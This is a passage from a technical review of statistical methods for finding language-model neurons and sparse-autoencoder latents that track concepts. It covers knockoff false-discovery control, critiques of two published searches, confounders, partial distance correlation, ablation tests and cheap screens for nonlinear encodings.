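Sharing 499 shuffles among all the neurons requires as many scores as running separate tests with 499 shuffles, so it would also take up to six days for 10,000 inputs. Unlike the separate tests, it produces a usable cut-off for the whole model. Dividing the neurons among 64 processors would cut the time to a little over two hours. A practical compromise is to use the chi-square test for every concept and check the results for a few concepts with the shared shuffles.

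The fast algorithm works only when the activation and the label are both single numbers and the distance between two values is their absolute difference. It can still handle categories such as weekdays if any two different days are at distance 1. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between seven yes-or-no labels, one for each day. The squared distance covariance is therefore half the sum of the squared distance covariances for the seven labels, and takes about seven times as long to compute. Weekdays placed on a circle need the slower method.

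### The length of the shortlist

With 1,000 inputs, Fan and Lv's n/log n rule would keep 144 of Llama's neurons, whatever the concept. If 5,000 neurons track the concept, a shortlist of 144 misses at least 4,856. If no neurons track it, or if someone shuffles the labels by mistake, the rule still returns 144 neurons, so it controls neither the family-wise error rate nor the false discovery rate.

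Kong, Wang and Wahba (2014), in *Using distance covariance for improved variable selection*, criticised the rule for ignoring everything about the data except the sample size. Their alternative ranks the variables by distance correlation and adds them to a set one at a time, starting from the top. After each addition, it calculates the distance covariance between the whole set and the outcome, stopping at the first decrease. They justify this with a theorem that adding a variable can't increase the true distance covariance if that variable is independent of both the outcome and the variables already in the set.

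In a study of 279 patients with ovarian cancer, the rule kept 82 of 12,042 genes, while n/log n would have kept 49. Previous research had linked five of the 82 to ovarian cancer, but this is weak support because we don't know how many of the other genes have such links.

The stopping rule has several problems when applied to neurons. The theorem assumes that the new variable is independent of the set, but neurons are often correlated. An exact copy of the first neuron would raise the squared distance covariance by a factor of √2 while adding no information, so the rule would keep accepting duplicates. Because distance covariance also depends on each neuron's scale, the researcher would have to standardise the activations first. The upward bias of the plain sample estimate grows with the size of the set, so irrelevant neurons can appear to help. Kong and colleagues give no guarantee about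 the number of false positives.

Corrections for multiple tests provide cut-offs that adapt to the data and have a known error rate, if their assumptions hold. Knockoffs are another option. Researchers can also shuffle the labels to estimate the false discovery rate directly for any cut-off. If 400 neurons have a C above 0.015 with the real labels and an average of 20 do with shuffled labels, about 5% of the 400 are probably false positives. Estimating this average takes far fewer shuffles than estimating a small p-value.

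When there are many inputs, significance alone is a poor guide to how many neurons to keep. With 100,000 independent inputs, the Bonferroni cut-off for C is only 0.00027, or a dCor of about 0.016, and almost every neuron may show some dependence at that sample size. A researcher can then add a minimum strength, such as a dCor of 0.2, and take as many of the highest-ranked neurons that pass both cut-offs as they can study closely.

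## Two published searches that controlled false discoveries

Two recent searches for units that track a concept included a limit on false positives. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for sparse autoencoder latents related to sentiment in a small language model. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to particular diagnoses in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each limit holds only under assumptions that the activations probably violate, and each study tested a different hypothesis from the one an ordinary screen tests. Neither study used distance correlation, but a distance correlation screen would face the same problems.

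### How knockoffs work

Enkhbayar used knockoffs, a method that gives every unit a synthetic copy and keeps the units that clearly score higher than their copies. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed this version of the method, which has four steps:

1. Generate a copy of every unit without looking at the labels. Exchanging any set of units with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all units and copies unchanged. If units 1 and 2 are correlated, for example, the copy of unit 2 must be equally correlated with unit 1.
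2. Score every unit and every copy against the label. Let W be the unit's score minus its copy's score.
3. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of units with W ≤ −t) / (the number of units with W ≥ t) is no higher than the target false discovery rate.
4. Keep the units with W ≥ t.

A copy contains no information about the label beyond what the real units provide. If a unit also adds no information about the label to what the other units provide, it is interchangeable with its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of W are also independent across such units. The number of units with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have W above t.

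This works for any relation between units and label, any number of units, and any score that treats units and copies alike. It needs no p-values. In exchange, the researcher must know the joint distribution of the activations. For normal activations with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is an exact recipe. Given a row of activations x, draw the row of copies from a normal distribution with

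mean x − xΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

where S is a diagonal matrix. Its entries determine how much each unit differs from its own copy, and all other covariances stay the same.

### Marginal and conditional hypotheses

An ordinary screen tests marginal dependence, which is whether a unit and the label are related when we ignore the other units. Knockoffs test conditional dependence, which is whether the unit and the label are still related once we know the values of the other units. A unit can show either kind of dependence without the other.

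| Unit | Marginally dependent? | Conditionally dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| The only unit that tracks the concept | Yes | Yes |
| One of two identical units that track it | Yes | No |
| Correlated with a unit that tracks it, but adds nothing | Yes | No |
| One of the two units in a balanced exclusive-or | No | Yes |

If two latents are identical, neither adds information about the concept once the other is known, so selecting either one counts as a false positive even if both follow the concept perfectly. Partial overlap weakens the evidence for each latent but doesn't remove it. For example, if ten latents each equal a normally distributed label plus independent noise of the same variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, which falls to 0.30 once the other nine are known.

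Candès and colleagues argue that marginal tests measure the wrong thing when variables are correlated, because a variable with no influence on the outcome can pass if it is correlated with one that does influence it. This argument is weaker for concept labels, because they describe the input and no unit influences them. A researcher who plans to ablate every unit that carries a concept also needs to find the units that duplicate others. The conditional test is more useful for finding a small set of units without redundancy.

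### Sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar ran Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder turned the model's hidden state at layer 3 into 32,768 latents. Estimating the covariance matrix requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar then fit a logistic regression on the 512 latents and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, and scored each latent by the size of its coefficient.

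With a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. Under the rule, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 10%.

Enkhbayar's results suggest that more than 25% of the 512 latents encode sentiment, although Enkhbayar concludes that only about 25% do and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". W was positive for 332 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. If the knockoffs are valid, irrelevant latents have a positive W about as often as a negative one, so they account for only about 180 of the 332. That leaves about 152 relevant latents, or 30%, give or take about 20 latents. This estimate is low because relevant latents can also have a negative W by chance.

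The rejected latents also averaged a W of 0.011. The threshold removed every value above 0.158 from this group but left negative values as low as −0.445, so pure noise would have averaged slightly below zero.

There are further reasons why a relevant latent might not be selected:

- **Redundancy.** The autoencoder computes all 32,768 latents from a hidden state of only 512 numbers, so many of them overlap. A latent that closely follows sentiment can fail the conditional test because others carry the same information.
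- **A linear score.** Logistic regression would miss a latent whose middle range marks one sentiment. It would also miss a balanced exclusive-or, although the knockoff framework allows scores that can detect one.
- **Copies that are too similar.** Enkhbayar used the same entry s throughout S, equal to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ or 0.95, whichever was smaller. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) describes this type of construction and warns that the method has no power unless relevant variables tend to beat their copies. A single pair of near-duplicates can weaken it for every latent. If two latents with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.99, s can be at most about 0.02, and every other latent with that variance then has a correlation of about 0.98 with its own copy.

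Enkhbayar also cites a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, and describes 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result. The ratio is the average W of the selected latents divided by the average size of W among the rejected ones. Selecting the top quarter of any set of numbers creates a gap between the two groups, and for normally distributed noise the ratio would be about 2. A ratio of 5.40 is evidence of some real signal, but it doesn't show that the rejected latents have none.

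Enkhbayar interprets the latents with the most negative W as misleading patterns that a correlation screen would wrongly select, but did not run such a screen for comparison. Under this method, about half of all irrelevant latents should have a negative W anyway. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole experiment, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher. Enkhbayar reports a single run, with one random draw of the copies.

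### Normal copies of sparse latents

Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents were jointly normal. The abstract states this, but the introduction says the guarantee requires no assumption of normality. Sparse latents are far from normal. One of the three highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A copy generated this way is nonzero on almost every sentence and often negative, so it is easy to distinguish from the original. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, which violates the condition in the first step.

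*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proved that errors in modelling the distribution can raise the false discovery rate, but only modestly if the model is close to the truth. Its bounds cover the worst case, so the actual rate may be much lower. The evidence on normal copies is mixed.

*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) includes a simulation with sparse variables. In each row, a random 30 of 100 variables shared the same normally distributed value and the rest were zero. With 200 rows, copies that matched only the means and covariances did not keep the false discovery rate at its 10% target, but copies from a neural network trained to match the whole distribution did. The simpler copies also failed with heavy-tailed variables, but they worked for genetic data with three possible values, which are not normally distributed either.

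Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*. They proved that normal copies control the false discovery rate in large samples for some scores that depend only on means and covariances, including Pearson correlation and ordinary regression coefficients, if there are enough strong signals and other conditions hold. Their proof doesn't cover penalised logistic regression, although it is also a linear score. Using a linear score doesn't guarantee this control, since the failed simulation with sparse variables used one too.

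It is therefore unclear how many of the 129 latents are false positives. Poor copies could also explain part of the excess of positive W values, in which case fewer than 152 latents might be relevant. Enkhbayar does not report the check that *Deep Knockoffs* recommends, which is to keep the real activations, simulate labels from a few chosen latents, and count how often the method selects the wrong ones.

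Better copies are possible. *GRIP2* (2026) converts each variable's ranks to a normal scale, generates normally distributed copies on that scale, and converts them back to the original values. A latent that is usually zero would then have a copy that is also usually zero. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate for Binary Feature Selection via Knockoff* (2018) gives an exact method for constructing copies of yes-or-no variables under certain models, which could suit latents recorded only as on or off.

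Distance correlation would need better copies than a linear score does. Suppose unit 1 is symmetric around zero and follows the label, and unit 2 is the square of unit 1 plus noise. The two units are uncorrelated, so the normal recipe can give unit 2 a copy that is pure noise. Unit 2 adds no information about the label once unit 1 is known, so selecting it would be a false positive. But its distance correlation with the label is positive and its copy's is zero, so with enough data unit 2 would always score higher than its copy. Fan and colleagues suspect that scores that use more than means and covariances generally need copies that match more than those.

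### Diagnoses in TabPFN

Knauer and Rodner took the opposite approach to redundancy and scored each neuron separately. They looked for neurons that respond strongly to one concept and weakly to all others. The data came from visits to a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, the broadest of which had 24 categories. The model, TabPFN, has 12 layers of 192 neurons, 2,304 in all. It predicted four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours.

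They began with the mutual information between every neuron and every concept, which can register nonlinear relations. They then calculated two further quantities:

- **Surprisal** is −log of the share of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high. The top neuron has a surprisal of log 2,304, or 7.74.
- **Selectivity** is the neuron's surprisal for one concept divided by its total surprisal for all concepts. It is 1 if the neuron stands out for that concept only.

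For each outcome, they picked the neuron–concept pair with the best balance of the two. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals.

| Outcome | Concept | Surprisal | Neuron's rank | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 5th | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
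| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that even the highest selectivity, 0.73, is too low for a neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

Surprisal depends only on a neuron's rank among the other neurons, so it doesn't test whether any of them is related to the concept. One neuron would have the maximum surprisal even if all 2,304 were unrelated to the concept, and none would stand out if all of them tracked it equally well.

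The p-value for surprisal is the neuron's rank divided by the number of neurons N, and the p-value for selectivity is (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1), where C is the number of concepts. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller p-value and apply a Bonferroni correction for 2NC tests. The smallest possible p-value for surprisal is 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction, so surprisal can never be significant. As they note, the result effectively depends on selectivity alone.

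The corrected p-value therefore depends heavily on the number of concepts. With all 24 broad categories, a selectivity of 0.53 would have a corrected p-value of about 0.003, not 0.89. The reported values fit 20, 18 and 16 concepts for the first three rows, perhaps because some categories were missing from the samples.

### Neurons that rank low for everything

The selectivity formula assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent. An unrelated neuron would then have an average surprisal of 1 for each concept. The neuron in the first row of the table has a total surprisal of 6.13/0.73, or about 8.4, which leaves only 2.3 for all the other concepts combined. If there were 19 other concepts, the neuron typically ranked in about the bottom eighth of all neurons for them. Its result is significant largely because it ranked so low for the other concepts.

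Such consistently low ranks would be almost impossible under independence, but a neuron can have them simply because its activation barely responds to differences between patients, which gives it low mutual information with every common diagnosis. For a rare diagnosis, the estimates are mostly noise, so any neuron can rank highly by chance.

Suppose 230 of the 2,304 neurons are in the bottom tenth for all of 19 common concepts. Each neuron's surprisals for these concepts then add up to at most 2.0. If the neurons' ranks for a twentieth, very rare concept are random, at least one of the 230 should reach a selectivity of 0.73 by chance, and the formula would give it a p-value of around one in a million. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption as a limitation and say it can fail when data is scarce or concepts are related.

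Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) have since replaced the formula. In *ConceptTracer*, they shuffled the patient records against the activations, using the same shuffle for all concepts so that related diagnoses stayed related. They recorded the highest score in each shuffle, as in the Westfall–Young method. They also dropped every diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases and used the mutual information itself instead of its rank.

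Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The best pairs for the four outcomes now involved common conditions such as obesity, depression and heart failure, and none involved congenital conditions or transport accidents. We would expect this if the earlier results were chance findings for rare diagnoses. However, the newer study used a later version of TabPFN with 24 layers and changed the scores as well as the test, so it is not a direct replication.

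### Joining a screen to error control

Knockoffs can't be applied to half a million neurons at once, because estimating the covariance matrix would need more than half a million inputs. Screening first and applying knockoffs to the shortlist avoids this problem, but using the same labels for both steps invalidates the false discovery guarantee.

Suppose a concept is unrelated to all of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons, and the neurons are independent of each other. With 1,000 inputs, the 100 neurons that correlate most strongly with the label would all have an |r| above about 0.12 by chance. Their copies are generated after this selection and are not themselves selected, so their |r| would typically be around 0.03. All 100 neurons would almost certainly have a clearly higher |r| than their copies. The method would then estimate a false discovery rate of (1 + 0)/100, or 1%, even though all 100 neurons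 are false discoveries.

On new inputs, the same neurons would have no advantage, and their W values would again be coin flips. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Feature Screening and FDR Control with Knockoff Features*, therefore split the data:

1. On the first part, score every variable against the label and keep the top d. The number d must be less than half the number of rows in the second part.
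2. On the second part, generate copies of these d variables, calculate W, and apply the knockoff threshold.

They scored the variables with projection correlation, which can also detect nonlinear relations and is less sensitive to extreme values than distance correlation, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of rows. They point out that distance correlation or Pearson correlation could replace it, and for a whole language model the fast algorithm for distance correlation would be much more practical.

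In their simulations, 10 of 5,000 variables were relevant. The screen used 250 rows and kept 100 variables, so at least 90% of the shortlist was irrelevant. The knockoff step used the other 750 rows, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. For a linear model with normal variables, it cut the shortlist to an average of 11.2 variables, of which 9.7% were irrelevant. It kept all 10 relevant variables in 99% of runs, and in 91.5% of runs when the response had heavy-tailed noise.

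The method has two limitations that matter for neurons. First, its guarantee assumes that the screen has kept every relevant variable. If the screen drops one, a correlated variable that was redundant can then provide information that no other variable on the shortlist does. Second, the knockoff step cannot recover a balanced exclusive-or pair that the screen has dropped.

The method also needs enough relevant units. The threshold rule has a 1 in its numerator, so a target of 10% requires at least ten selections, even if no unit has a strongly negative W. If only three neurons track a concept, the method will usually return nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that the method can reliably find all s relevant variables only if the target is at least 1/s.

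Enkhbayar cut 32,768 latents to 512 using only their activations, not the sentiment labels, so this step did not need separate data. But it may have discarded many relevant latents that are rarely active.

Splitting the data helps less when the second step is an ordinary test of each neuron. With distance correlation, a Bonferroni-corrected test of all of Llama's neurons requires the number of inputs times C to exceed 27.2. If we use a first part of the data to narrow the neurons to 1,000, the threshold for the second part is only about 15.5. But a neuron also needs a value of about 8.4 in the first part to reach the top 1,000, assuming nearly all its competitors are unrelated to the concept. The total of about 24 saves only an eighth of the inputs, so testing every neuron on all the data is simpler.

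Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests every concept this way, using about 10,000 yes-or-no indicators of whether each sparse autoencoder latent is active in a text. The aim is to find concepts that differ between groups of texts, such as survey answers from the treatment and control groups of an experiment. The researcher can limit either the probability of k or more false positives, which is the family-wise error rate when k = 1, or the probability that the share of false positives in the list exceeds a chosen value. The second option is closer to what Enkhbayar wanted to report.

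Carlson's method uses resampling to account for correlations between latents without requiring a model of their distribution, but its guarantees hold only in large samples. It tests each latent's dependence on the concept without conditioning on the other latents, so duplicate latents can all pass. With two groups and a yes-or-no indicator of whether a latent fires, a difference in means captures any dependence between them, but the indicator discards any information in how strongly the latent fires.

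## Confounders and causal tests

The error limits in the last two sections apply mainly to units that are unrelated to the label. They don't exclude units that depend on the label for an uninteresting reason. A unit and a label can both vary with a confounder, a third variable such as word frequency, position in the text, sentence length or topic. No correction for multiple tests removes the resulting dependence, because it is real.

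### Confounders that only change the spread

Suppose a researcher averages each unit's activations over a passage, and the French passages have four times as many tokens as the German ones. For a unit that has nothing to do with language, averaging over four times as many independent tokens halves the standard deviation of the averages but leaves their mean unchanged, so the unit's r with the label "French" is 0. But if half the passages are French, its dCor is about 0.22 and its C about 0.05, above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.027 for 1,000 inputs. Nearly every unit in the model could pass. Tokens in real passages are correlated, which would weaken the effect.

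A Pearson screen responds only to confounders that shift a unit's mean activation. Distance correlation also responds to confounders that change the spread or shape of the unit's activations. Position is a likely source of both kinds. Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a neuron's usual level and spread at the same token can differ between the first line of a short program and a line twenty lines in.

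Pearson screens can also select a neuron because of a confounder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of a small Qwen model by their correlation with the model's loss on arithmetic questions in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. For one selected neuron, the ten questions with the lowest activations were all multiplications whose answer could be picked from the options by its last digit. The neuron may respond to this type of question and correlate with the loss only because such questions are easier or harder than the rest. Zhao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

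Good results on held-out data don't rule out a confounder, because the held-out data usually contain it too. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a model is retrieving a domain name or IP address from a record in its prompt. Detectors built on 20 attention heads ranked every positive held-out example above every negative one in all five models. But they also flagged every prompt that asked for an IP address and contained no record, so they were responding to the wording of the question.

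### When almost everything is significant

The smallest C that passes a test shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs.

| Independent inputs | C needed, one test at 5% | C needed, all of Llama's neurons | The same as a dCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 0.000027 | 0.005 |

With a million inputs and a balanced yes-or-no label, a neuron with bell-shaped activations passes the stricter test if its mean activations with and without the concept differ by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Confounders probably shift almost every neuron by that much, so most of the filtering has to come from a minimum effect size, such as the dCor of 0.2 suggested earlier.

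*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether latents that seem to track reasoning merely respond to certain words. It inserts three of a latent's most activating tokens into text that contains no reasoning, and counts the latent as token-driven if its activation rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations with a p-value below 0.01.

However, a minimum effect size removes only weak confounding. The units in the French and German example have a dCor of 0.22, so they would still pass.

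### Partial distance correlation

The obvious repair is to subtract the confounder's contribution. Ordinary partial correlation does this by fitting straight lines that predict the unit and the label from the confounder, then correlating what is left over. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, proposed a counterpart for distances. For a unit X, a label Y and a confounder Z, it is

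pdCor = (R²xy − R²xz · R²yz) / √[(1 − R⁴xz)(1 − R⁴yz)]

where Rxy is the distance correlation between X and Y. The formula is the one for partial correlation, with squared distance correlations in place of r. Geometrically, it treats each centred distance matrix as a vector, removes the part of X's and Y's matrices that points along Z's, and takes the cosine of the angle between the remainders.

Kontemeniotis and colleagues tested partial distance correlation in the 2025 paper that includes the filtering experiment described earlier, with 1,000 runs per setting. In one simulation they generated X, Y and Z independently, then added Z to both X and Y. The resulting X and Y are independent given Z, so a test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of runs. With 10,000 rows, the permutation test of partial distance correlation rejected in 56% to 65% of runs for the twelve pairs of distributions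 without a Cauchy variable, and in 29% to 38% for the three pairs with one. Partial Pearson correlation stayed between 4% and 6%, apart from one Cauchy pair at 1%. The error of partial distance correlation grew with more data, since its rejection rate for the twelve pairs was only 14% to 20% with 50 rows.

An example from Székely and Rizzo explains the failure. Let X, Y and Z be normal, with X and Y each equal to Z plus independent noise of the same variance as Z. The correlation between X and Y is 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.707 with Z. Since 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, the partial correlation is exactly zero. The squared distance correlation is 0.206 between X and Y, and 0.432 between each of them and Z. Since 0.432² = 0.187, the subtraction leaves a remainder, and pdCor is 0.024. Multiplying the two correlations with Z gives the correlation between X and Y, but the same does not hold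 for distance correlation, which is a nonlinear function of r. Under the chi-square approximation, a pdCor of 0.024 is large enough for a unit like X to reach the Bonferroni cut-off for all of Llama's neurons with about 1,100 inputs.

pdCor can also be zero when a dependence remains. Székely and Rizzo construct three normal variables for which this happens. The balanced exclusive-or is a more extreme case, since all three pairwise distance correlations are zero and so is pdCor. Conditional independence is a statement about X and Y at each value of Z, and three pairwise scores don't contain enough information to check it.

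The formula also explains another of the simulations. Kontemeniotis and colleagues generated independent X and Y that both influenced Z, which makes X and Y dependent once Z is known. With up to 500 rows, partial distance correlation detected this dependence in about 5% of runs, no better than chance. Because X and Y are independent, R²xy is zero and the true pdCor can't be positive, but the chi-square test rejects only for high positive values.

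Both coefficients failed when the confounding was nonlinear. X was log|Z| + Z² plus noise, and Y was sin Z + log₁₀|Z| plus noise. With 10,000 rows, partial Pearson correlation wrongly rejected the conditional independence of X and Y given Z in 17% to 97% of runs, depending on the distribution of Z, and partial distance correlation did so in 0.2% to 81%. Partial distance correlation had the lower error rate for six of the eight distributions, but a researcher would not know in advance whether a particular confounder would cause few errors.

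### Matched inputs and shuffling within strata

Removing the confounder from the data is safer. Wilam does this for Python constructs in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. For the *for* loop, one set of prompts has the word "for" at the start of a loop, and another has the same word in a string, a comment, a name or a different grammatical role. A generator samples the surrounding code, its length and its nesting at the rates found in public Python files. Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's removes the response to the word itself. Wilam then divides this difference by the usual spread of the neuron's activation at the same kind of position, with positions grouped into 20 combinations of token type and place in the prompt.

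These controls change the shortlist. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position, typically only 73% to 87% of the original top 5% of neurons stayed in the top 5%. Changing the proportions of the surrounding constructs shifted the scores more than twice as much as generating new prompts from the same recipe did.

The matching was also imperfect. For eight compound statements, including *for*, the two sets of prompts still differed in how often other constructs appeared. The largest gap for each statement was between 19 and 68 percentage points, above the planned limit of 15. Ordinary prose is likely to be even harder to match than generated code. Wilam's score is a difference in means, but computing distance correlation on the same two sets would also detect differences in spread.

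When writing new inputs isn't practical, the researcher can divide the existing ones into strata, groups with nearly the same value of the confounder, such as passages of similar length. The researcher then calculates C within each stratum and averages the results. To find a cut-off, the researcher shuffles the labels only within each stratum. In the French and German example, an unrelated unit has almost the same spread for both languages within a stratum, so its average C is close to zero.

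Calculating one C over all the inputs and shuffling within strata would also be valid, but strongly confounded units would then score highly in every shuffle and raise the Westfall–Young cut-off for all the other units.

Stratifying makes the screen somewhat less sensitive. With ten equal strata, the nC needed for a Bonferroni-corrected screen of Llama rises from 27.2 to about 42 under the chi-square approximation. Strata in which every input has the same label contribute nothing, so if all the French passages were longer than all the German ones, no analysis could separate language from length. Stratifying also controls only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

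### Changing the units

Even an unconfounded relation between a unit and a concept doesn't show that the model uses the unit. In an early study, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared ranking units with changing their values. They ranked the 768 hidden-state components in each of three layers of a multilingual BERT model by difference in means, by the weights of a linear classifier, and by a classifier that fits normal distributions.

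In most settings, ablating about 400 components in layer 2 by setting them to zero did not change the predicted words, whichever ranking was used to choose them. A second test moved components towards their average for another value of the attribute, such as from feminine to masculine, with larger steps for higher-ranked components. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the 50 components ranked highest by difference in means changed 37% of predictions to the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 to zero changed none in this way.

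The normal-distribution ranking gave the best small sets for training classifiers but was usually the weakest for these edits. Difference in means was usually the strongest, partly because the edit moves each component in proportion to its difference in means, so ranking by that difference selects the components that the edit moves furthest.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests one reason why a unit can track a concept without affecting the output. It separates latents that detect patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the next token. In Gemma 2, amplifying a latent that detected a concept well but had little influence on the output barely changed the text. Choosing latents by their influence improved steering two to three times. Choosing them by labels that describe the input will tend to select the detecting kind.

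Kadir and colleagues compared a causal ranking of neurons with a correlational one. Their "neurons" are single dimensions of an attention head's output. The causal ranking used the drop in the correct answer's log-probability when they set a neuron to zero. For the correlational ranking, they sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and measured how much information the bin gives about the label, which can detect a response that rises and then falls. The two rankings had the same top neuron in one of five models. In three models, the top neurons were different dimensions of the same head, and in the last they were in different heads. Comparing only the top neurons is a strict test, since a few neurons with overlapping signals are enough to change which one ranks first.

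A causal test doesn't rule out confounding either. In one model, a detector built on the top neuron in the causal ranking separated the two classes perfectly on the original data but did worse than guessing on records from another source.

Testing neurons one at a time may also be too noisy to confirm a shortlist. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of ablating each neuron on two halves of the data, and the effects had a rank correlation of only 0.059 between the halves. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781. A group's effect usually had the opposite sign from the sum of its members' separate effects. It therefore makes sense to ablate a shortlist together before testing its members.

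Wilam's results support testing neurons in groups. At the end of training, setting the top 5% of neurons for a construct to zero raised the model's loss more than doing the same to an equally large random group, for 14 of 16 constructs. The typical difference was 0.40 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability of the right token by about 1.5. A single sparse autoencoder latent can also have a measurable effect. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating one of the ten most name-selective latents in a layer of GPT-2 lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with that latent's preferred name, and by almost nothing on other prompts. But ablating the top five together reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%, so the model could still do the task without them.

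Selective neurons can also be irrelevant to the task. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found neurons in an image model that respond to speckle noise, but restoring their activations to their clean-image values did not improve the model's reconstruction.

### Causal tests for nonlinear units

None of these studies reports what happens when researchers change units that a nonlinear score finds and Pearson correlation misses. Kadir and colleagues used a ranking that could find such units but don't say whether any of its top neurons responded nonlinearly. Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic neurons by causal influence, then looked for patterns and found that some were periodic or range-tuned. Their ablations show that such neurons can affect the model's arithmetic, but don't measure how often a nonlinear screen would pick neurons that have an effect.

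The closest causal test is in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the range typical of the target concept. This damaged the target concept about as much as always setting the neuron to zero, and reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. But the study selected neurons by their highest activations rather than by a score that detects ranges.

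The standard edits can also fail on nonlinear units. The neuron described earlier outputs 1 with the concept and either 0 or 2, equally often, without it. Its mean is 1 in both cases, so the edit that Antverg and Belinkov used would not move it. Holding it at its mean, a common form of ablation, would change its output only on inputs without the concept, making them all look as if they had it. A researcher who measured the damage only on inputs with the concept would conclude that the neuron does nothing.

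Copying the neuron's activation from a matched input with a different label avoids this problem, because the neuron actually takes the copied value for that label. If a neuron is active over only a tenth of a scale, the researcher should also measure the effect on the inputs where the edit changes its activation, because averaging over the whole scale would dilute the effect about tenfold.

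## Cheaper screens that also catch nonlinear encodings

Researchers can often find a nonlinear unit without distance correlation. If they can guess the shape of its response, a small change to the activations or labels often makes an ordinary linear score sufficient. Other measures work without such a guess, but each is weak on some shapes. For each of three noise-free units from earlier sections, the table shows the result of the suitable screen that takes the least compute.

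| Unit | r | dCor | Cheap screen that finds it | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with the concept, 0 without | 0 | 0.67 | Pearson on the distance from the unit's mean | 1 |
| On for the middle tenth of a scale | 0 | 0.27 | Analysis of variance over 20 bins | 1 |
| Cosine with ten periods over 0 to 99 | −0.02 | 0.056 | Analysis of variance by last digit | 1 |
| The same cosine, period unknown | −0.02 | 0.056 | Chatterjee's coefficient, 100 inputs | 0.44 |

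### Transforming activations and labels

The simplest way to catch nonlinear encodings is to correlate the label with |x − x̄|, (x − x̄)² or an on/off version of x, where x is the unit's activation and x̄ is its mean. Each version takes about as long as another Pearson screen. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) reports that Pearson correlation took 0.0002 seconds for 10,000 inputs. At that rate, screening all of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons would take about a minute and a half.

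For the unit that outputs +1 or −1 with the concept and 0 without it, |x − x̄| equals the label, so r rises from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean matters for the neuron that outputs 1 with the concept and 0 or 2 without it. Its output is never negative, so |x| equals x and r stays at 0, but |x − x̄| gives an r of −1.

Transforming the activation doesn't help if a unit has only two activation values, because any function of two values is a linear function of them. For the range-tuned unit, the researcher can instead fold the label by replacing y, which runs from 0 to 1, with |y − 0.5|. This moves the middle of the scale to one end and raises |r| to 0.52. The folded label misses a unit tuned to a range centred at y = 0.25, but the original label gives that unit an |r| of 0.29, so it helps to screen with both labels.

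Neither kind of folding detects the cosine, but if the researcher suspects a period, correlating the unit with a cosine and a sine of that period works perfectly.

### Analysis of variance over bins

A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the encoding can divide a numeric label into bins and treat each bin as a category. The score is then the correlation ratio η, as for weekdays, and this analysis of variance takes one pass through the data. With ten equal bins, the range-tuned unit's active interval straddles two bins and η is 0.67. With twenty, the edges of the interval match bin edges and η is 1.

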